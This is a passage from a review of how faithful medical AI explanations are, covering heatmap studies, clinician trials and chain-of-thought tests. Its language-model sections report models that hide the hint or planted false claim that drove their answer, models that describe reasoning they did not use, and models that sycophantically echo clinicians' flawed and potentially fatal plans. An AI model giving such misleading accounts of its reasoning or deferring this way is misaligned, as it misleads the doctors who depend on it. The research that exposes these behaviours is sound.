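More recent work suggests false alarms are a bigger problem than Adebayo and colleagues found. For *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help tell cats from dogs. In the third, no picture had it.

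Networks from the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. The researchers then applied five heatmap methods to every network, using test pictures with and without the watermark.

The heatmaps highlighted the watermark for every network, including those trained on images without one. The watermark's presence in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't depend on any network.

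A well-known demonstration used a heatmap as evidence that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues later used the same method with the same settings, and the heatmap marked the watermark whether or not the network used it. The original classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap alone was weak evidence that it did.

These were pictures of pets, and nobody has shown that medical heatmaps are equally misleading. But a chest drain is also a bright object with sharp edges, so a heatmap might well highlight it even if the drain doesn't affect the model's output. A better test, where the software allows it, is to delete the drain from the image and run the model again.

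### More favourable tests

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner got better results on chest X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart after adding a cue to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The cue was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or an obstruction across the bottom of the image. For testing, they kept only images in which adding the cue changed the prediction, so they knew the network was relying on it. They measured what share of the cue's pixels was among the top 10% in the heatmap.

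SHAP did extremely well on the tag but much worse on the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its patches and a long line does not. Attri-Net, an interpretable network that maps the evidence for each disease and bases its predictions on those maps, did best overall. Gradient methods did poorly. For example, Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue.

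This doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues knew where the cue was and used a computer to measure the overlap, rather than relying on a person to notice it. The results from Sun and colleagues do show that the choice of heatmap method matters, so a hospital shouldn't treat all heatmaps as equivalent.

A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to detecting a cue nobody expected. Its network explains single images and also produces a picture of what it associates with each disease in general. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was clearly visible in the picture for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the picture for edema (fluid in the lungs), although nobody had linked the text to edema. The paper suggests this happened because the two conditions often occur together. A reader can notice text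 in these pictures without knowing to look for it, but a subtle change of texture would be much harder to spot.

A general picture of the model's behavior is also better for detecting a shortcut. *ExSum* (2022) points out that saying a model relies on a watermark is a claim about every image that contains it, whereas an explanation of one output covers only one image.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a classifier instead of human readers to check explanations for signs of a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a model with the shortcut, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

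The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the cue, the images and the type of explanation. On one set of images, its accuracy with heatmaps was at least 0.98 for every cue. It also succeeded on images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, although the researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use. Explanations can therefore contain information about a shortcut that doctors would not find by looking at them.

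The experiment used simple computer-drawn shapes, not medical images. Although the paper describes the cues as unknown, the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same cue. A hospital facing a truly unknown cue has no such examples.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simulation, ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, but pure noise scored 0.965. Similarity scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a reason to give more weight to the study of 200 people.

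### Radiologists with and without heatmaps

None of these tests involved doctors making diagnoses. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed them. All the radiologists got the same AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also got a heatmap.

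| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overridden | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of images with lesions and the share of images without lesions that a reader classified correctly. Heatmaps raised it by 4.7 percentage points. Readers with and without heatmaps detected the same share of lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

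The last two rows show why. Radiologists with heatmaps made fewer false overrides, but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 50 images. On average, then, heatmaps led each radiologist to follow about four more correct outputs and about 0.3 more wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for this AI and these images, but it would be worse with an AI that was wrong more often. The difference in overriding wrong outputs is based on only five images, so it may be due to chance.

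The experiment measures whether heatmaps help radiologists working with an ordinary, imperfect AI system in which nobody had planted a shortcut. A University of Michigan trial, by contrast, gave clinicians deliberately biased models.

Doctors' enthusiasm for AI explanations is a poor guide to how much the explanations affect their decisions. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, showed ten UK radiologists simulated AI advice on how far lung cancers had spread. The radiologists were more willing to adopt a system with any of three types of explanation than one with no explanation. But across all their cases, only one decision changed after a radiologist saw an explanation.

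When an explanation exposed a flaw in the AI's logic, such as a crude rule based on distance from the main tumour, participants interviewed in that study often blamed the explanation instead of the AI. A developer who relies on such feedback could end up removing the most revealing explanations. The explanations were mock-ups that a radiologist helped prepare, so the study can't show how well real ones would perform.

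### The dispute over post hoc explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias for decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating the model thoroughly instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring explanations of black-box systems, because in practice that means requiring post hoc explanations.

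Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, answer critics whose central objection is that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. But a statement such as "this score rises when a drain is present" can be true of a model without reproducing all of it. The experiments with planted cues are better evidence against heatmaps, because they show that the explanations in use often fail to support even a statement that simple.

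Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations are not a reliable way to detect shortcuts, but defend their use on other grounds, including that they help people understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions and justify those decisions. They add that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. That is fair, although a doctor can ask a colleague further questions, which isn't possible with a heatmap.

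Senoner and colleagues concluded that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The second half of that conclusion comes from a parallel experiment with factory workers inspecting circuit boards, who overrode 96.9% of wrong outputs with heatmaps and 86.4% without. Radiologists overrode fewer wrong outputs when they had heatmaps. The radiology experiment therefore supports the claim that heatmaps can make radiologists more accurate, but not that they help radiologists catch the AI's errors.

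The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks, spotting wrong answers and spotting shortcuts. Suppose an AI reports a lesion and the heatmap marks a rib. The radiologist recognises the rib and dismisses the alarm, so the heatmap has helped her spot a wrong answer without revealing a shortcut. If the heatmap instead marks a chest drain in a patient who does have a collapsed lung, it may have revealed a shortcut even though the AI's answer is right.

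The drain shortcut is most dangerous for untreated patients, whose X-rays contain no drain for a heatmap to mark. This is the unknown-cue situation in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, where explaining a single output helps least.

The critics are therefore right that clinicians shouldn't treat these explanations as a safeguard against shortcuts, but the defenders have a good case for using them to decide where to look. Amann and colleagues describe a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial its alerts made no significant difference because dispatchers rarely acted on them. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, which Amann and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the dispatchers' lack of trust. Highlighting the words that triggered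 an alert might have helped, though it could also have made false alarms more persuasive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that explanations had both positive and negative effects.

### How much one odd heatmap should change a clinician's mind

Suppose 10% of the models a hospital might buy rely on a shortcut. Odd heatmaps, such as those that mark a tag or a tube, appear for 60% of these models' outputs and 20% of sound models' outputs. These figures are invented to illustrate how to weigh the evidence. Imagine 1,000 models that each produce one heatmap.

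| | Odd heatmap | Normal heatmap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound model | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 heatmaps that look odd, 60 come from shortcut models. One odd heatmap therefore raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 25%, so the model is still probably sound. A normal heatmap lowers the probability to about 5%, since 40 of the 760 normal heatmaps come from shortcut models.

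The result depends on how much more often shortcut models produce odd heatmaps than other models do, which is three times as often in this example. If heatmaps marked tubes equally often in both kinds of model, as Clark and colleagues' findings suggest they might, an odd heatmap would leave the probability of a shortcut at 10%. To raise it to 50%, odd heatmaps would have to be nine times as common in shortcut models.

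A second odd heatmap, from another patient, is usually not independent of the first. If the software tends to mark any bright tube, it will do so for both patients, and the second heatmap will add little evidence. If the two were independent, the second would raise the probability from 25% to 50%.

Prior knowledge affects the result more. If a radiologist has good reason to think that half of models of this type rely on drains, the same odd heatmap raises her estimate that this one does from 50% to 75%.

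All these figures concern the model, not whether it is right about the patient in front of the doctor.

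## Checking a language model's written reasoning

Separate software calculates heatmaps and factor lists, but a language model writes its own explanation, which reads like a colleague's argument. For example, the model may write that an infection is more likely than a blood clot because the patient has a fever and a raised white cell count. A doctor can follow and dispute each step, which isn't possible with a heatmap.

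A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text so far. If the model writes its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before its answer, the reasoning can therefore affect the answer. But the answer may still depend mainly on the question and the rest of the prompt. Ordinary training does not require the reasoning to describe the calculation that produced the answer.

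According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, each step in a faithful account of a model's reasoning must matter enough that replacing it with its opposite could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps, and the account must include every important cause. They also require the logic to be sound, although a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning faithfully.

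Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The equivalent in medicine would be a model that based its answer on a note template but explained it by the patient's symptoms. Of the 35 medical AI papers they examined, 14 relied on chain of thought to interpret a model.

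### Three models and 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. They then blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked the question again. The paper calls this removing a reasoning step, although the researchers removed evidence from the question rather than lines from the reasoning.

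The answer changed after about 10% of removals for ChatGPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons were added after the model had reached its answer. One of their own examples suggests instead that the question still contained the removed information. They blanked the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" in a question about a baby, but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even a model that relied on the infections would therefore be expected to keep its answer.

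The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares percentages of very different totals. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected wrong answers 31% of the time and spoiled right ones 5% of the time. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so removals corrected the equivalent of 2.5 questions and spoiled 4.6. Accuracy fell for all three models, as one would expect if the phrases mattered a little.

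In the second, more convincing test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong, and asked the model for a short explanation with its answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

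The hint works like the hospital tags planted in X-rays. Because the researchers know the hint changed the answers, they can check whether the explanations mention it. Two of the models gave medical reasons instead. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but chose the hinted answer equally often whether or not it did. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions.

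Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer might know it. Failing to mention the hint is a bigger problem, because a doctor who reads the explanation can't tell that the answer came from it. A less direct cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every worked example was B, the models wrongly chose B for only 1% or 2% of the test questions.

Researchers disagree about how to score such tests. *CRoS* (2026) counts a question only if the model answers it correctly without the hint and gives the hinted wrong answer with it, which leaves less doubt that the hint caused the error. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and counts the reasoning as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. That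 is a lenient standard for a doctor, who needs to know about the hint even if some of the stated reasons also affected the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. Physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople found ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. These ratings measure how plausible the answers are, not whether they are faithful.

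### A newer model and its hidden working

Newer versions have replaced all three of those models. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on 8,627 questions. To each question they added one false sentence that either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave made-up clinical evidence for it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% of the time after the made-up evidence.

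Attributing an assertion to an authority raised the share of planted answers by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the share by 4 points. A real record can contain similar errors, such as a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next, although the study used only artificial sentences and multiple-choice questions.

In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention the false assertion, and 61% of the replies that omitted it gave the planted answer. An explanation that shows no sign of outside influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

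Many current models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before a shorter reply. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the traces of two openly available models, which mentioned the false sentence far more often than the replies did. At least 94% of traces from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, mentioned it, compared with 7% of its replies when the sentence was a bare assertion.

The researchers then had another language model look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of these answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, but at most 32% when it read any model's replies. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the instructions for this check after studying the same data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a clinician who uses one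 usually sees only the less informative text.

### Does removing a detail measure faithfulness?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 exam questions with three measures:

- The Explanation Stability Index is the average similarity of a model's reasoning when it answers the same question ten times.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of the clinical concepts a model cites whose removal from the question changes its answer.
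- The Perturbation Stability Score covers three rewordings of the question, and includes the share that get the same answer as the original.

For example, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Its answer changed when the researchers removed three of them, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.60. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, seem to be diagnoses the model inferred, so it is unclear what the researchers removed from the question.

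The average faithfulness score was 0.233, with 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this difference the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then give plausible medical reasons. They may be right, but a completely faithful model could produce the same difference.

A hypothetical model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: fever, cough and a shadow on the X-ray. It always lists the findings it used.

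| Patient | Findings listed | Removals that change the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Fever, cough, shadow | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Borderline case | Fever, cough | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Both explanations are equally faithful, but the clear case scores 0 because any two findings are enough. A model is also most likely to get clear cases right, so correct answers would tend to have lower scores.

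Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also object that the test by Afolabi and colleagues cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that other information duplicates. They add that a changed answer doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. The results from Bolla and colleagues support this point, since some models also changed their answers after a harmless rewording.

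| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did, so their faithfulness scores may mostly reflect unstable answers. Instability could also explain why models that gave the same answer every time had lower scores (a correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a term can disturb the rest of the question or leave other clues in place, so the score can be too high or too low.

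In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from models' written reasoning, replaced key words or cut the text short, then had the models continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. The models still had the original question and could have solved it afresh, so the result shows that they didn't need the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", which is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, and accept that it may still help a reader check the answer.

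The researchers also changed clinical details in the questions. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 models with visible reasoning, 73% of edits to severity, age, sex or the presence of a finding produced no detectable change in either the reasoning or the answer.

It was often reasonable for the models to keep their answers, because two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and, for 98.5% of them, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. The models' failure to mention the edit is more worrying, though a model might take a new fact into account without repeating it. Most of these 11 models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

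### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

A model's written reasoning can be useful to a doctor even if it didn't determine the model's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

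Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The smaller gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first item on its list.

| GPT-4's advice | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
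|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, about 30% of radiologists followed it whether they saw its full reasoning or only a diagnosis. When its diagnosis was correct, they followed it slightly more often with faulty reasoning than with correct reasoning, which suggests that they were judging the diagnosis more than the argument.

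Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But it still had an advantage when they analysed all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct.

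The trial is good evidence that this format can improve diagnosis, but it did not test whether the reasoning was faithful. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases in the step-by-step group, which is too few to show how radiologists generally respond to wrong reasoning. Other trials deliberately gave physicians wrong language-model advice.

### The model's agreement as a second opinion

Doctors often tell a language model what they suspect before asking for its assessment. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the reply. They used 61 published hospital cases and eight models, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions: without a clinician's opinion, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps,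 and with a flawed opinion that omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose. The researchers instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

They did so anyway, and the share of replies with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the models had the expert's list. The correct diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often, but the models may have copied it from the expert's list. After a flawed opinion, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, with a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro.

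Models also repeated flawed next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. The replies presented the steps as the model's own plan, so a doctor could mistake them for independent support.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the model. Sometimes the model had started with the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one. At other times the model was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

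| | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% |

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o switches to the doctor's answer, the probability that the doctor is right rises only from 50% to 51%, because GPT-4o switches for almost anyone. If GPT-5 switches, the probability rises to about 81%. But GPT-5 also rejected about three quarters of the correct arguments, so its refusal to switch is weaker evidence that the doctor is wrong.

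Giving reasons sometimes made a wrong clinician less persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 74% of cases when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one, but in 43% when the clinician gave reasons for it. The study used scripted conversations, which are shorter and tidier than real ones, and did not measure what doctors did with the model's replies.

A second opinion is valuable because the other person might have disagreed. A model that has already been given the doctor's opinion is less likely to disagree, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. How much weaker depends on the model.

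### Checks a clinician can make

**The doctor should look up each cited fact in the chart.** If an explanation depends on a high potassium level, the doctor can find the result and its date. The original result is a better source than a later note, which may contain a copied error. This check can expose invented, misread or outdated facts. Correct facts show that the argument is about this patient, but the answer may still have come from something the explanation doesn't mention, so the doctor should also look for important findings it leaves out. A false fact weakens the argument but doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong, since GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation.

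A doctor who has told the model their suspected diagnosis can test its agreement by asking again without giving an opinion. This needs a new conversation because the model still uses earlier messages in the old one. If the new reply doesn't include the suspected diagnosis, the model was probably repeating the doctor's opinion. If it does, the agreement is stronger evidence, unless the notes pasted into the prompt contain the same opinion. Doctors can avoid the problem by asking the model before offering a view.

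When the prompt has to include the doctor's view, stating uncertainty can help. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the doctor was not confident in their own reasoning. In the three models they tested this way, the correct diagnosis then appeared at least as often after a flawed opinion as with no opinion. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

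Repeating the question also helps filter out stray suggestions. When Lopez and colleagues kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated fell from 32% to 5% on average. The filter kept 73% of the helpful steps. Few doctors will run a question 20 times, but software could do it for them. However, a model that relies on a shortcut may give the same wrong answer every time.

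The doctor could test whether the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter by rewording the history, reordering the findings or removing the ward's standard headings. If the answer changes, it may depend on the edited detail, but it may also have changed by chance. If a model recommends admission in 80% of runs and discharge in the rest, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Running each version several times makes the comparison much clearer. If the edit had no effect, there would be only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that this model would recommend admission in all five runs of the original and none of five runs of the edited version.

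If the answer stays the same, the doctor has learned only that this change made no difference for this patient. The model may still rely on another cue, or the other evidence may outweigh the cue the doctor changed.

A doctor who reverses an important finding in the patient's history should check the model's explanation as well as its answer. If the edited history says the patient has no fever and the model still cites a fever, its reasoning does not describe the case it was given. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the remaining findings may still support it.

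## What clinicians did when the advice was wrong, and what helped

Clinicians can check an AI recommendation in several ways, but doing so takes time and some initial suspicion. Researchers have shown clinicians wrong recommendations without telling them to be suspicious, then scored their decisions.

### Models built to rely on shortcuts

The most direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was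 a cause, and they could choose more than one.

The first two vignettes had no AI advice and measured baseline accuracy. In the next six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Three of these used a standard model and three used a biased one, and participants did not know which. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap whenever a score was above 50.

The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. Each participant saw only one of them:

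- One always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- One always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- One always rated COPD as likely when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Each model gave the standard scores for the other two diseases. Clinicians usually know a patient's age and weight, but few would think of an image filter as a possible cue.

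Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 68.3% to 77.8%. The table shows how it changed with AI advice.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
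| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians' accuracy fell to about 62%, a net loss of about 15% of the judgments they would otherwise have got right. That loss is serious, but they still made most of those judgments correctly despite the bad advice.

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The interval rules out a full recovery, but heatmaps could have recovered more than half the loss or made it slightly worse.

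The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. The trial's design makes this likely, because all three biased models over-reported a disease. The trial therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts that cause a model to miss disease, such as detecting collapsed lungs by looking for a chest drain, which an untreated patient wouldn't have.

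### Why the heatmaps did not help more

The researchers meant the biased models' heatmaps to look wrong. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and that the team expected participants to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80.

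That heatmap is harder to interpret than it sounds. A clinician who sees coloured bones has to work out that the model was detecting age and that age had produced the pneumonia score. It would be easier to assume that the heatmap was faulty, and heatmaps do sometimes mark features that a model ignores.

Many participants also had little reason to look for a shortcut. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 66.7% did not know AI models could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before. The researchers thought clinicians might need training with heatmaps, or that text might work better than images, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Text has no clear advantage so far, since in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, full written reasoning did not make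 radiologists less likely to follow GPT-4's mistakes.

The Michigan trial measured accuracy, not whether clinicians noticed the model's shortcut. A clinician might realise that the model rates every 85-year-old as likely to have pneumonia and still agree with it, because pneumonia is common at that age. Another might override the model because the lungs look clear, without knowing what drove the score. Participants also saw the biased model's advice on only three patients, very few for recognising a pattern.

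### Highlighted regions and similar cases

The type of explanation can affect how readily physicians accept advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from what they believed was an expert-level AI. Six of its recommendations were right and two were wrong. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the recommendation. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, which the AI had supposedly matched to the patient's.

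| Physicians' accuracy | Highlighted regions | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighted regions clearly helped when the advice was right. The small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. Because six of the eight recommendations were right, average accuracy was higher with highlighted regions (75.5%) than with similar cases (70.5%).

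Physicians who saw highlighted regions spent less time on the advice and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. The physicians did not rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful, so they may not have realised that the type of explanation affected them. Highlighted regions seem to have worked by making people accept advice faster, which helps only when most of the advice is good.

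No group diagnosed these X-rays without AI, so we can't tell how much of the low accuracy (below 27%) came from over-reliance. Some physicians would have got them wrong anyway, because the radiologists who selected the cases had included known difficulties. Radiologists also wrote the advice and made the explanations by hand, so the experiment shows how physicians respond to two styles of explanation, but not whether either style can reveal what a real model relies on.

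### Right doses with scrambled explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested the effect of a wrong explanation on its own. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw a list of the factors behind it. Doses chosen with the list were significantly closer to the panel's than those chosen without AI, but not significantly closer than those chosen with the AI's dose alone.

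For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that none of the resulting items made medical sense. The clinicians still saw the AI's real dose and did not know the explanation was nonsense. The AI helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for clinicians with one to three years' experience.

These clinicians responded to absurd explanations, whereas absurd heatmaps made little difference in the Michigan trial. It is less clear that they responded badly, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who kept a good dose but became less sure of it could have scored lower, even though doubt is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. The test had eight clinicians and ten cases, too few to settle the question.

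The unscrambled explanations raise a different concern, which is that they may have become less faithful to the dosing model when the developers adjusted them to agree with medical knowledge. For example, the developers limited the weight the explanations gave to missing records. After the adjustments, experts judged 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but the model itself had not changed. If it relied on missing records, which is a plausible shortcut, the adjusted list could hide that.

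### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In mid-2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

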